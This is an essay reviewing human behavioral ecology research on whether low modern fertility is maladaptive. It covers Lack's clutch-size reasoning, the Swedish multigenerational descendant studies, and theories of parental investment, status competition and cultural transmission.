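# Is low modern fertility maladaptive? What human behavioral ecologists have found, and what it implies for the claim that humans are misaligned with genetic fitness

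## What would make low fertility maladaptive

The demographic transition is the historical fall of a population from high death and birth rates to low ones. It began in Europe in the late eighteenth century and has since reached most of the world. The fall in births puzzles biologists because natural selection spreads heritable traits that lead to more descendants, yet people in rich countries mostly stop at one or two children or have none, though they could feed and house a large family more easily than nearly all of their ancestors. Since the 1980s, researchers in human behavioral ecology (the study of how human behavior varies with circumstances, using models that assume people act as if maximizing fitness) have argued about whether small families really leave people with fewer descendants and, if they do, why people have them.

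Demographers use "fertility" for the number of children a person has, not for the biological capacity to have them. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), the latest official estimates, puts global fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. It puts more than half of all countries below the replacement level of 2.1, at which a population keeps its size in the long run without migration. Nearly a fifth are below 1.4, including China, Italy, South Korea and Spain, according to the UN's July 2024 announcement of the figures. *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (Chamie 2026) reports that the US rate has reached a record low of 1.6. The global figure may already be out of date. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and his coauthor Patrick Norrick think humanity as a whole is now probably below replacement, according to their abstract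 in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026).

### Vining's challenge

The decline in fertility was a puzzle for evolutionary theory because people cut their births while their resources were growing, and the wealthy and high-ranking often cut theirs the most. Cully and Shenk (2024), in *Ecological Evolutionary Demography*, trace this challenge to Daniel Vining, who directed it at sociobiology, the study of the biological basis of social behavior. Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, took the field's "fundamental postulate" to be that individuals use favorable environments to increase their genetic share of the next generation. But in modern cities, people with more wealth, success or measured aptitude had fewer children. Vining found a positive relationship only among people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, an unusual period of rising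 fertility, and noted that sociobiologists tended to cite those same people in support of the postulate. In the paper's subtitle, Vining called the mismatch "the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology."

Wealth can seem to reduce fertility in a whole population even when richer people have more children within each group. This can happen if, for example, city-dwellers are both richer and less fertile than villagers. Cully and Shenk cite a study of Mongolia by Alvergne and Lummaa that found something similar. Once the researchers separated town from country, wealthier people had higher lifetime reproductive success, although women's education was still associated with markedly fewer births. The recent fertility decline also doesn't fit the old picture of wealth lowering fertility, since Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find it concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and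 among poorer, less educated women.

So the second of Vining's facts holds less generally than the 1986 paper suggested, but this doesn't refute the first. Even if the rich have somewhat more children than comparable poorer neighbors, both may be having far fewer than they could raise.

### Lack's birds

Having two children is not necessarily maladaptive for people who could raise five. The ornithologist David Lack explained why in the 1940s, using the number of eggs birds lay.

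Many biologists then thought that clutch size served the species. Some thought birds in dangerous places laid more eggs to keep the species going, while others thought birds held back so that the population would not exhaust its food. Lack answered that selection works mainly on individuals. If some birds lay fewer eggs than they could successfully raise, for the good of the population, their neighbors will leave more young and the inherited restraint will disappear. V. C. Wynne-Edwards, the best-known defender of selection between groups, called this individualist assumption "the chief obstacle" to accepting the group view, as Perrins (1964) quotes at the start of *Survival of Young Swifts in Relation to Brood-size*. Lack's side largely won, so small human families would not count as adaptive merely because they relieve crowding or save resources for everybody.

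Lack did not think that individual selection favors the most eggs, either. Some twenty years after first proposing the idea, Lack, in *The significance of clutch-size in waterfowl*, restated it: the normal clutch should be the one that on average leaves the parent "the greatest number of surviving offspring." The arithmetic is short. Let *n* be the number of chicks and *s(n)* the chance that each survives. The parent then leaves

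*n* × *s(n)*

survivors. Another chick raises *n*, but it also takes food from the rest and so lowers *s*. Going from two chicks to three increases the brood by half, which pays only if each chick keeps more than two-thirds of the survival chance it would have had in a brood of two.

Swifts are close to that line because they catch insects in flight and depend heavily on the weather. English swifts lay two eggs, sometimes three. *The Breeding Biology of the Swift Apus apus* (1951) reports that, over five summers, broods of three produced more young than broods of two in the two good summers but fewer in the three bad ones. A follow-up, *Further Notes on the Breeding Biology of the Swift Apus apus* (1956), found that parents normally raised all of a brood of three only in fine weather. Given enough bad summers, a swift that always laid three eggs would have more births but fewer surviving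 young than one that always laid two.

Researchers have since moved chicks between nests in many species to see whether larger or smaller broods would have done better. *Clutch Size* (Godfray, Partridge and Harvey 1991) reviewed the bird experiments and concluded that the observed clutch is usually equal to the most productive one or a little smaller. Sometimes the gap is large, as in a McGraw Hill teaching text's example of 4,489 great tit nests recorded over 22 years, including 603 in which Oxford researchers had added or removed young. The average clutch was eight eggs, but nests with twelve left the most survivors. The text concludes that Lack was wrong, which seems too quick, because a bird can breed again. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder 2016) explains that kestrels with enlarged broods produce more surviving young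 that season but are more likely to die, and so produce fewer surviving young over a lifetime.

The age at which offspring are counted also matters. Lack counted chicks that left the nest, but a badly fed chick may fledge and then die in its first winter, so Godfray and colleagues prefer to count young that survive to breed, or grandchildren. These later counts are the relevant ones for people in rich countries, where almost every child survives and any harm from a large family would have to appear later, in the children's own prospects of having children. A couple with two children would do better by stopping only if a third child reduced each child's expected number of descendants by more than one-third. For a couple with one child, a second would have to reduce it by more than half. These effects would be large, but the theory doesn't rule them out.

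### What to count

*Fitness* is a person's genetic contribution to later generations relative to others in the population, and researchers usually estimate it by counting descendants. Behavior is *maladaptive* when it yields lower fitness than an available alternative in the same environment. Neither definition depends on whether the population replaces itself. In a country that averages 1.3 births per woman, a woman who raises two children contributes more than average to the next generation, even as the population shrinks. A whole population could fall below the replacement level of 2.1 births per woman without anyone behaving maladaptively, provided that having more children would not have given any of them more descendants.

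Counting children can also mislead because it ignores when they are born. If everyone in two family lines raises four children, each child carries half of a parent's genes, so the founder's genetic contribution doubles every generation. If one line has its children at about 25 and the other at about 30, after 150 years the contribution has doubled six times in the early line and five times in the late line, growing 64-fold rather than 32-fold. If everyone raises only one child, the contribution halves every generation, so the late line retains more of it. Cully and Shenk therefore warn that fertility alone predicts fitness poorly when a population is growing or shrinking, as nearly every modern population is.

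*Inclusive genetic fitness* also counts a person's effects on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness. A woman's child carries half of her genes, and her full sibling's child carries a quarter on average. A woman who gives up having one child therefore breaks even if her help lets her full siblings raise two children they would not otherwise have had. A count of her own descendants would miss this contribution. A childless person could therefore in principle have high inclusive fitness, though how often that happens is an empirical question.

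### Testing instead of presuming

In a 1998 review, the anthropologist Monique Borgerhoff Mulder sorted evolutionary explanations of the transition into three groups, which Cully and Shenk still use. Some researchers argue that low fertility is optimal because parents must divide limited time and resources over a lifetime, and under modern conditions they do best by having fewer children and investing more in each. Others explain it by cultural evolution, in which people come to have small families by copying others, such as prestigious people who have few children. A third group argues that low fertility is a maladaptive response to novel conditions by a psychology that evolved under different ones.

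The optimality view and the maladaptation view disagree about how low fertility affects the number of later descendants. The cultural view is mainly about how small families spread, and it could be true whichever of the other two is right. That is a reason to establish the effect on descendants before debating the causes of low fertility.

A separate dispute is whether anyone should expect the count to favor small families. Borgerhoff Mulder's fieldwork among the Kipsigis, a farming and herding people in southwestern Kenya, bears on it. *Responses to Environmental Novelty* (Borgerhoff Mulder 1996) examined bridewealth, the livestock and cash that a groom's family pays to the bride's, in 200 marriages between 1952 and 1991. Until about 1981, grooms' families paid more for brides who had reached puberty early, and such women have more children. They also paid more for brides from at least four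 kilometers away, who spent less time helping their own mothers and so gave the husband's household more dependable labor. Both premiums disappeared in the marriages of 1982 to 1991.

By then, Kenya's total fertility had also fallen, from 8.2 births per woman in the mid-1970s to 6.7 in the mid-1980s. Land had become scarce, schooling cost more and raised earnings more, and men were earning a growing share of household cash. If additional children and additional labor in the maize fields had both lost value, a fitness-maximizing suitor would stop paying extra for them, which is roughly what Kipsigis families did.

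This is weak evidence that small families increase fitness. Borgerhoff Mulder concedes that there are in effect only two periods to compare, that the causes are inferred from correlation, and that the study never shows that the men's new behavior increased their fitness. But the study does show people adjusting to conditions new to them in the direction that a fitness model predicts, which is a reason not to assume that modern behavior is maladaptive without checking.

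Some evolutionary psychologists had argued that there is no reason to assume in advance that any particular modern practice is adaptive. Borgerhoff Mulder replied that there is also no reason to assume that it isn't, and no principled date, such as the invention of farming, after which fitness stops explaining what people do. Taken literally, both claims can be true, so whether a practice is adaptive has to be settled with data. Two decades later, Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder judged that modern low fertility probably does not maximize fitness, based on studies that followed descendants over several generations.

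### Four questions that get confused

A behavior is maladaptive if it lowers fitness now, compared with what the same people could have done instead. Much of the argument about modern fertility comes from confusing the question of whether low fertility is maladaptive in this sense with other questions.

No animal can foresee how its choices will affect the number of its great-grandchildren, so, as Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder point out, every animal relies on imperfect proxies. Among the Kipsigis, a bride's build may have been one, since families paid less for "skinny" brides than for "plump" ones, and plumpness has some association with early puberty. A proxy that evolved because it raised fitness can lower fitness once circumstances change faster than selection can revise it. Biologists call this adaptive lag, or evolutionary mismatch. Whether a motive evolved because it raised fitness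 is therefore a separate question from whether it raises fitness today.

Whether behavior is adaptive is also a separate question from what people want. The Kipsigis had no idea that they were paying more for girls who matured early, and most did not know one another's exact ages. Their payments tracked reproductive value for decades, though nobody had that as a goal. Conversely, a couple who cared only about having many descendants might invest everything in one child, mistakenly expecting that to work best. We can't tell what people are aiming at from their birth rate, which matters when writers on artificial intelligence describe humans as misaligned with genetic fitness.

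Evolutionary theory gives no reason to expect that what is good for people will coincide with what increases their fitness. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder note that selection should lead parents to sacrifice their own well-being, and that of any one child, whenever further births would leave more descendants. In the Kipsigis study area, some families were trying to feed seven or more surviving children from two or three hectares of land. Such parents may have been very successful in terms of descendants and still have had excellent reasons to wish they had stopped at four children.

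## Testing whether smaller families leave more descendants

The case that small families are adaptive depends on what happens in later generations. Two children with long schooling, some money and a secure place in society might together give their parents more grandchildren or great-grandchildren than four who had to share their parents' resources. This argument extends Lack's reasoning about swifts to later generations.

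### How fewer children could lead to more descendants

Several theorists have built models in which smaller families can leave more descendants. Each model requires something parents can pass on that helps later generations have more children. In models the anthropologist Alan Rogers published in the 1990s, it is wealth. Parents who split an estate among fewer heirs leave each heir richer. If richer heirs have more children, having as many children as possible may not produce the most descendants.

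Ruth Mace applied the idea to a real economy in 1998, and set out the model again in *An Adaptive Model of Human Reproductive Rate Where Wealth Is Inherited* (2000). The Gabbra herd camels in a part of northern Kenya too dry for farming. A Gabbra man needs a herd to support a family and almost always gets it from his father, so brothers compete for camels. In Mace's model, parents decide repeatedly whether to have another baby, and at the end of their reproductive lives they decide how to divide the herd among their sons. Droughts can kill the animals, and a household with very few may never recover. Mace used a computer to find the decisions that would produce the most grandchildren. When children take few resources to raise, large families often produce the most. When each child takes more, the best family size falls and each heir gets a larger share. Lower mortality alone changes little.

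James Boone and Karen Kessler (1999) proposed that parents might leave more descendants in the long run by having fewer children and investing more in the family's rank, because high-ranking families get food and shelter first in a famine or an epidemic. As an invented example, suppose a line of large families has grown to 16 people and a line of small, high-ranking families to 4. If a famine kills nine-tenths of the large line but half of the small one, an average of 1.6 people survive in the large line and 2 in the small one.

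Sarah Hill and Kern Reeve (2005) treated family size as a competition between parents. In their model, advantages grow over time because a child who starts with slightly more resources wins more in the next contest and can invest those gains in turn. Parents who spread their resources over more children then lose out to parents who concentrate them on fewer, even if both began with the same amount.

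These arguments were about what could happen. Stulp, Sear and Barrett (2016) point out in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* that much of the early work on low fertility examined whether it could be adaptive in the long run, without studying what people actually did.

Good evidence supports one part of the mechanism, that siblings can reduce one another's reproduction when they compete for an inheritance. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder describe a natural experiment in rural Ethiopia, where the government redistributed land to some families but not others. Among families that still relied on inheritance, men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children. Among families that received land from the government, siblings made little difference.

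But competition over an inheritance doesn't by itself favor small families, because parents can divide the inheritance unequally. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder find that parents before the demographic transition usually did this, for example by leaving the farm to the eldest son. These parents had "heirs and spares," and the spares could still add to their parents' descendants.

### How large the advantage would have to be

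The number of grandchildren a parent can expect is

*children × share who survive × average number of children per survivor*.

In a hypothetical case, one couple has four children, another has two, and 99% of the children in both families survive to adulthood. If the survivors from the larger family have 1.8 children each, that couple can expect about 7.1 grandchildren (4 × 0.99 × 1.8). To have as many grandchildren, the couple with two children needs each survivor to have 3.6 children, twice as many, because survival is the same in both families.

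A smaller advantage could be enough if it lasted for generations. This example ignores deaths and assumes that in every later generation, members of the small family's line have 2.4 children each and members of the large family's line have 1.8. The small family has fewer grandchildren (4.8 to 7.2) and great-grandchildren (11.5 to 13.0), but more great-great-grandchildren (27.6 to 23.3). An advantage of one-third in each generation would therefore be enough, but a researcher who stopped counting at grandchildren would wrongly conclude that the large family leaves more descendants in the long run.

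But somebody has to use the advantage to have more children. If the well-educated heirs also keep their families small to give their own children the best start, the lineage gets richer without growing. Its social position would then lead to more descendants only in a crisis of the sort that Boone and Kessler describe.

### Albuquerque and Uppsala

Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster, John Bock and Sara Johnson published the first large test in 1995, in *Does Observed Fertility Maximize Fitness among New Mexican Men?* They used interviews with 7,107 men in Albuquerque between 1990 and 1993 to test whether men with moderate numbers of children had the most grandchildren, and found that they did not. Children from smaller families got more education and earned more, but they did not have enough additional children to make up for their smaller numbers. In 2002, Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues cited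 the study in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* as evidence that modern fertility does not maximize fitness.

The Albuquerque study covered only men in one city and went no further than grandchildren. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) used much better records, from Sweden. The researchers started with about 14,000 babies, all the live births at Uppsala University Hospital from 1915 to 1929. After losses and exclusions, 13,672 people remained, and the researchers followed their registered descendants to the end of 2009. They also knew the occupations of the babies' parents and roughly how many children those parents had.

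They could therefore test the two halves of the adaptive hypothesis separately. The results supported the first half. Children from families with one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher than those from families with seven or more, and family incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher, after adjustment for the parents' occupation and other circumstances at birth. They were also much more likely to enter university. The benefits were greatest in families that already had high status, and some lasted to the great-grandchildren.

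The second half failed, because children and grandchildren from small families did not go on to have more children than those from large families. Large families did lose more children in the first generation, which offset part of their advantage, but about a tenth of the children in that cohort died before age 15. In Sweden today, small families have much less to gain from better child survival.

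Goodman and colleagues then counted the descendants of the cohort members themselves, who had 1.7 children on average. The number of later descendants rose with the number of children in almost a straight line, for people from both high-status and low-status homes, and didn't level off even among those with the largest families. If a moderate number of children were best, it would have risen and then fallen. People would have left the most descendants by having far more children than average.

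In *Social and biological determinants of reproductive success in Swedish males and females*, Goodman and Koupil (2009) had already found the same for grandchildren. They note that earlier studies of twentieth-century Americans and Germans also found that the number of grandchildren rose in proportion to the number of children, or even slightly faster.

Counts of this kind can detect a disadvantage of large families where there is one. In *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (2008), Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa used church registers covering three generations in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland. Among landless families, each additional birth added fewer grandchildren as families grew, but this was not true of families with land. So the straight line in Sweden doesn't arise just because people with more children have more chances to become grandparents.

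### What could mislead the count

Researchers can't move children between households the way ornithologists move chicks between nests, so all of these studies compare families that also differ in other ways. Richer parents can afford more children and can also give each of them more, which could hide a real tradeoff between the number of children and how much each one receives. Similarly, people with big houses often have expensive cars, even though money spent on one can't be spent on the other.

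In Sweden this bias was probably small. The line was straight within both status groups, and parental status had little effect on descendants' fertility. All the recorded circumstances at birth, including the parents' occupation and number of children, explained only 1.7% of the variation in the cohort members' estimated fitness. Wealth therefore had too little effect to hide a large disadvantage of large families, though unrecorded differences, such as parents' health or temperament, could still hide some of it.

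Fertility also runs in families. If people from large families want large families, their preferences could mask the harm done by having to share their parents' resources. The inheritance may be partly genetic. Yirka (2014), in *Researchers find genetic link between number of children and grandchildren produced*, describes a study of twins born between 1915 and 1929 that found a genetic link between how many children people had and how many their children had. But *The impact of parental investment on lifetime reproductive success in Iceland*, which used genealogies from 1700 to 1920, found no detectable correlation between parents' and their offspring's number of children, though people with more children still had many more grandchildren.

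How much this matters depends on the question. To find out which people are contributing most to later generations, we should count all their descendants, whether their children had large families because of genes, upbringing or anything else. The problem is more serious if we want to know what would have happened if a particular couple had had a third child, because that couple might not have passed on a taste for large families. Even so, the couple would lose by having the third child only if the harm exceeded the one-third threshold from Lack's arithmetic. In Sweden, people from families of seven or more had slightly higher estimated fitness than people from families of one or two, by 0.12 standard deviations, so a preference for large families would have to be masking a very large harm.

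Another problem is that counting descendants at a fixed date favors lines with shorter generations. In the Uppsala data, the children of high-status parents started their own families at an average age of 27.2, compared with 25.8 for the children of low-status parents, and gaps persisted in the next two generations. The two groups had similar numbers of grandchildren, but by 2009 the low-status lines had produced more of the cohort's great-grandchildren because some in the high-status lines had not been born yet.

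Goodman and colleagues dealt with this by estimating how many more children each living descendant would have, given that person's age, sex and existing children. They multiplied each estimate by the descendant's relatedness to the original cohort member (one-half for a child, one-quarter for a grandchild, and so on) and summed the results. The number of grandchildren, a nearly complete generation, correlated with this total at 0.97. The correlation was 0.84 for the number of children and only 0.73 for the incomplete count of great-grandchildren, so counting a later generation does not always give a better measure.

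Evidence from spotted hyenas, another species with inherited social rank, also favors counting grandchildren. *The legacy of privilege* (2026) found that, in both sexes, a hyena's number of grandoffspring predicted its expected genetic contribution to the population better than its number of offspring did. This is a reason to distrust studies that stop at children, but the Swedish result doesn't depend on such a count.

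The benefits of small families could still arrive after four or five generations, but the Uppsala figures give little reason to expect it. The number of children that the cohort's parents had explained 2.0% of the variation in their children's education, 1.1% in their grandchildren's and 0.3% in their great-grandchildren's. If resources compounded as Hill and Reeve suppose, we would expect the advantage to grow or at least to last. Instead it faded, and it never led to additional births.

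Boone and Kessler's argument about crises is harder to rule out. Sweden has had no famine or demographic collapse since 1915, so its records can't show which families would survive one best. But someone could make the same argument after any number of generations without a crisis. The argument also requires the next crisis to favor the descendants of small families by a wide margin, even in societies that try to feed and treat everybody. That could still happen, but the possibility carries little weight in judging how low fertility has worked out so far.

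Finally, all these studies count only a person's own descendants, so they miss the effect of help given to other relatives. If a childless aunt pays for a niece's education, the studies don't count any children the niece has as a result toward the aunt's reproductive success. But it takes two extra nieces or nephews to replace each child forgone, and the siblings who would have to produce them mostly have small families too. Help to relatives could explain low fertility in general only if those siblings would have far fewer children without it. None of these studies measured that, and the gap is probably more important for particular childless people than for the average.

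### Wealth and the verdicts

These results led Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder to conclude in 2016 that families are much smaller than any optimizing model would predict. Lawson and Chen (2025), in *When parental care hurts*, go further. They think the evidence sharply contradicts the adaptive models, and that "we can conclusively state" that modern parenting, insofar as it goes along with low fertility, is maladaptive at the parental level. The last phrase matters, because in their account parents who invest heavily in a few children usually make those children better off and lose descendants by doing so. (They suspect that *over*parenting harms the children's fitness as well, but say that nobody has yet tested this properly.)

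Stulp and Barrett (2015), in *Wealth, fertility and adaptive behaviour in industrial populations*, argue against "simplistic claims regarding maladaptive behaviour in humans." They reviewed studies that followed people over time, most of which reported that wealth increased fertility. This weakens Vining's argument, which relies on the low fertility of the rich.

The results depend partly on how wealth is measured. Stulp, Sear and colleagues (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II*, analyzed an American survey that has followed 12,686 people born between 1957 and 1964. Women with higher incomes tended to have fewer children, whereas people with higher net worth (assets minus debts) tended to have more. A high income can mean a demanding job, which makes raising children harder, but savings provide security without taking up anyone's time. The results also depended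 on choices such as whether to include former prisoners or several members of a household, and other researchers using the same survey had reached different conclusions.

Wealth also had little variation in family size to explain, because many people, rich and poor, stopped at two children. Among white Americans in the survey, two-child families were about twice as common as they would be if births had occurred at random with the same average.

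Stulp and Barrett's evidence is about whether richer people have more children than poorer people, while the Swedish evidence is about whether people would leave more descendants if they had more children than they do. The answer to both can be yes. Suppose rich couples average 2.2 children and poor couples 1.8, and that either would leave the most descendants by having five. Wealth then raises fertility, but both groups still fall far short of five. Stulp and Barrett also say that fertility seems to fall below the level that would maximize fitness. In *Ecological variation in wealth–fertility relationships in Mongolia*, Alvergne and Lummaa (2014) ask in their subtitle whether Vining's central problem is "not a problem after all." The difference between rich and poor could turn out not to be a problem even if small families in general still are.

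Lawson and Chen are right about the direction, at least for the Western populations in these studies. Small families gained so much less than they needed to that none of the known biases could easily explain the shortfall. "Conclusively" is somewhat strong, because the best evidence comes from one cohort in one unusually equal country. The verdicts also aren't independent, since David Lawson co-wrote the Swedish study and both reviews.

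The remaining disagreement is about what alternatives people actually had, because "maladaptive" is defined relative to those alternatives. Stulp and Barrett stress economic insecurity as a reason for having fewer children. A couple who stop at one child because they prefer to spend more on that child have given up descendants they could have had, but a couple who wait for steady work until they are too old to conceive may have had no good option. Both appear in the Swedish registers as people with few children, so researchers can't tell them apart by counting descendants.

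## Explaining the shortfall: parental investment, status and cultural transmission

The men in Albuquerque and the families in Uppsala had fewer children than would have maximized their number of descendants. In most proposed evolutionary explanations, a tendency that raised fitness in the past, such as training children well, competing for rank or copying successful people, lowers the number of births in a rich society.

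### Investing more in each child

Hillard Kaplan developed the most detailed of these explanations, much of it with Jane Lancaster. It rests on *embodied capital*, his term for the health, strength, skill and knowledge that a person builds up. *An Evolutionary and Ecological Analysis of Human Fertility* (Kaplan and Lancaster 2003) treats growth and learning as investments, which use energy that could have gone into having babies but increase what a person can produce later.

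Human foragers invest heavily in their children because they live on food that is hard to get. Young chimpanzees can feed themselves after about age six, according to Kaplan and colleagues, but hunter-gatherer children eat more than they produce until late adolescence or early adulthood. Adults don't reach their peak at the hardest kinds of foraging until their mid-thirties. Parents and grandparents supply the missing food. How much training is worthwhile depends on the local food, since a child can pick fruit without much practice but needs years to learn to hunt. Kaplan and colleagues therefore expect selection to have favored parents who notice how much skill improves foraging where they live and adjust their support to match.

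These parents don't need to plan the size of their families, because the mother's body largely regulates when she conceives. Breastfeeding delays the next pregnancy, and a woman who is short of food or working very hard is less likely to conceive. When the family finds more food than it needs, she recovers sooner and the next baby comes earlier. As long as all wealth was food, people who produced as much food as they could over a lifetime would also have come close to maximizing their fitness.

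Money breaks this link, because a family can put extra income into land, savings or school fees, none of which the mother's body turns into another baby. Meanwhile, parents gained reasons to invest more in each child. Employers began to pay more for skills, which raised the returns to schooling. Mortality fell, so an educated child had more years to earn, and parents more often paid the full cost of raising a child. In an invented example where a child costs one unit a year for 20 years, the expected cost of each birth is 14 units if 30% of babies die at birth and 19.8 units if only 1% do. That is about 40% more, even with no extra spending on school.

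In Kaplan's models, the number of children a couple can have is

*total parental income ÷ average investment per child*.

Growing wealth can reduce fertility if the amount parents want to invest in each child grows faster than their income. A couple whose income doubles, but who want to invest four times as much in each child, will have half as many children. Kaplan and colleagues think that rich families started having fewer children first because their children were more likely to survive and because educated parents got more out of each year of their children's schooling. Poorer families followed as public health and public schools improved.

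That takes fertility down to about two. Kaplan and colleagues explain the further fall by delay. They argue that educated people still mostly want two children but spend years on their own training first. They also argue that these people take longer to choose a partner, because putting children through college may take two incomes and divorce has become more common. Some run out of time to have the children they want, and reliable contraception leaves fewer unplanned births to make up the difference.

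Their analyses of American survey data fit this account, but they don't regard them as definitive tests, partly because they ran some of them before forming the hypotheses. A Chilean study, *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, found that women in the highest socioeconomic groups had the fewest children and the shortest gaps between them, which looks like catching up after a delay. But the anthropologist Heidi Colleran (2015), in *Fertility decline and the changing dynamics of wealth, status and inequality*, found no evidence in rural Poland that more education delayed the start of childbearing.

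Kaplan and colleagues also described below-replacement fertility as occurring mainly among educated people, whereas Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent decline is concentrated among poorer, less educated women. The theory can allow for this if the returns to schooling have risen for poorer families too, but someone would have to show that they have.

### Did parents ever trade numbers for quality?

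Kaplan's theory relies on a *quantity–quality trade-off*, the idea that each further child leaves less parental investment for the others. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder argue that this trade-off explains little of the variation in fertility before the demographic transition. If it had been important, parents with the most births should often have ended up with fewer surviving children than parents with a moderate number. Among the !Kung, foragers in southern Africa, one study found that children died more often when births came close together. But later studies of how many children foragers had over a lifetime found no such increase in deaths. In farming populations, high fertility is associated with lower child survival, yet Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder found only one study in which the parents with the most births had fewer surviving children.

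They give several reasons why large families are at so little disadvantage. Children in farming and foraging households start producing food early, and relatives help to raise them. Many children also died from infections or food shortages that better parenting could not have prevented, so parents would often have gained nothing by having fewer children and looking after them better.

This objection does more damage to the psychological half of Kaplan's theory than to the physiological half. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder agree that a mother's energy reserves regulate her births, and they concede that differences in wealth may hide a real trade-off. But they doubt that people had much practice at limiting births to improve their children's prospects. If such limiting is new, Kaplan's theory still has to explain how a psychology that once governed weaning and training came to govern family size.

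Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder suggest that people may be postponing births mostly for their own advancement. That would help to explain why many people build up money and qualifications but never have children, which is hard to explain as investment in children. Kaplan's theory also includes delay for training, so the two accounts differ partly in emphasis, but they can be tested against each other. If parents limit births for their children's sake, a rise in the cost of schooling should mainly discourage people who already have one or two children from having another. If people are protecting their own careers, the rewards for a few more childless years should mainly affect when they have their first child, even among people who never expect to pay for college.

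A correlation between long schooling and small families can arise in either direction, so researchers have to follow people year by year to tell which affects the other. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder cite one such analysis, which found that, at least in some contexts, having children interrupts education more than education holds back childbearing.

### Competing for rank

Schooling can teach a child useful skills, which are valuable even if every other child learns them. It can also help the child compete for a few good jobs, but only if other children stay behind. *Status Competition, Inequality, and Fertility* (Shenk, Kaplan and Hooper, 2016) presents a model that includes both benefits. In the model, parents invest in a child's embodied capital and status, meaning rank relative to others. Under conditions like those of the demographic transition, they invest more in both and have substantially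 fewer children, especially where inequality is high and competition for status is intense.

Because rank is relative, what one family needs to spend depends on what other families spend. In Ruth Mace's earlier model of the Gabbra, setting up a son cost a number of camels that parents could not change. Mace later argued that parents in modern cities push up the cost themselves through runaway competition. Suppose 100 children compete for 10 places at a good school. If every family doubles its spending on tutors, every child becomes more expensive but there are still 10 places, and a family that stops paying will fall behind.

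Economists have reached a similar idea. Mahler, Tertilt and Yum (2025) start with an account of South Korea in which parents compare their children with other people's, and apply it to more countries. They ask whether birth rates are now inefficiently low, which is possible if parents would have more children and spend less on each, provided that other parents also spent less per child.

In Hill and Reeve's model, parents also compete, but the winners eventually have more descendants. The status account requires only that people want rank because rank used to bring more children, even if it no longer does. *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* found some support for this among men. Their social status did not correlate with how many children they had, but it accounted for as much as 62% of the variation in their potential fertility, which the study estimated from how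 often they had sex. So high-status men were still doing what would have produced more children without contraception and monogamy.

Yong, Lim and Li (2023), in *When social status gets in the way of reproduction in modern settings*, argue that modern life keeps this motive active too much of the time. In their account, ancestral humans lived among at most about 150 people, mostly relatives, and could keep up with them. City-dwellers meet far more people, many of them much richer. Because people judge their standing by comparison, someone who earns $50,000 where the average is $70,000 can feel less successful than someone who earns $30,000 where the average is $10,000. Paul Hooper expressed the same idea in *Conspicuous consumption may drive fertility down* (2016), saying that "our evolved psychology may be misfiring."

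The most direct evidence comes from two experiments in *Desire for social status affects marital and reproductive attitudes* (Lim, Li and colleagues, 2023). Hedrih (2023) describes their design in *Desire for social status may lead individuals to marry later*. In the first experiment, 268 single, childless people under 40 read one of two texts. One asked them to imagine that moving up the social ladder was a major purpose of their lives and important to everyone they knew. The other asked them to imagine spending hours looking for lost keys. They then gave the ages at which they would like to marry and have a first child, and chose between investing all their resources in one child and dividing them among several. The second experiment, with 451 people, added a group that read nothing.

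In both experiments, people who had read about status wanted to marry and have children later, and they were more attracted to having one child. Hedrih reports that they wanted to wait five to six years longer on average. Such a large effect from a short text is a reason to doubt that it changed what they wanted for themselves. After imagining being devoted to their careers, they may have answered as such a person would. The experiments also measured stated preferences, not actual marriages or births. Li, Lim and colleagues (2015), in *Too Materialistic to Get Married and Have Children?*, found in Singapore that people with more materialistic values viewed marriage and children less favorably and wanted fewer children, but this study also measured only attitudes.

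Comparisons between countries don't obviously help the theory either. Income is more unequal in the United States than in Italy or South Korea, yet fertility is higher. Defenders could reply that intense competition lowers fertility and can occur even in a fairly equal society, but then they need a measure of competition that doesn't rely on fertility itself.

A general rise in incomes would be a better test. Kaplan's original theory implies that if the returns to skill stayed the same, parents could afford more children of the same quality. But if parents are competing for rank, their rivals have also become richer, so keeping up costs more and births may not increase. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* similarly predicts that people's surroundings affect how many children they intend to have by prompting comparisons with others, as well as through income and housing.

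### Copying other people

People could also come to have small families without working out that doing so benefits them. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson start from the fact that imitation saves effort. It is often hard to tell which of a successful person's habits led to the success, so it can make sense to copy many of them, even though some will be useless or harmful. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, describes how this could lower fertility. Most people can become parents, but few can become chief executives, and those who win such positions have often given up time they could have spent raising children. They are also more visible than other people. A parent of six passes values on to six children, whereas a teacher with one child and 25 new pupils a year reaches 750 pupils in 30 years.

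A preference can therefore spread while the people who hold it have fewer children than everyone else. In one model that Colleran reviews, low-fertility preferences take over despite strong natural selection against them if people learn a lot from their peers and feel little pressure to conform to the old norm. Another model connects several groups with different levels of education. Small families spread from the more educated groups to their neighbors, who then start having fewer children at a lower level of education than they would have in isolation. This could explain why later fertility declines often began in poorer places than earlier ones did.

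Lesley Newson and colleagues put more weight on who people talk to. They assume that people encourage relatives to have children slightly more than they encourage others, because a relative's children add to their own inclusive fitness. In a village where most conversations are between relatives, even a weak bias of this kind can maintain a high-fertility norm. When people move away for school and work, they hear more from friends and colleagues who have no genetic stake in whether they have children, and the norm gradually shifts toward smaller families. If Newson and colleagues are right, fertility should fall as relatives make up less of people's social networks, even where the costs of raising children haven't changed.

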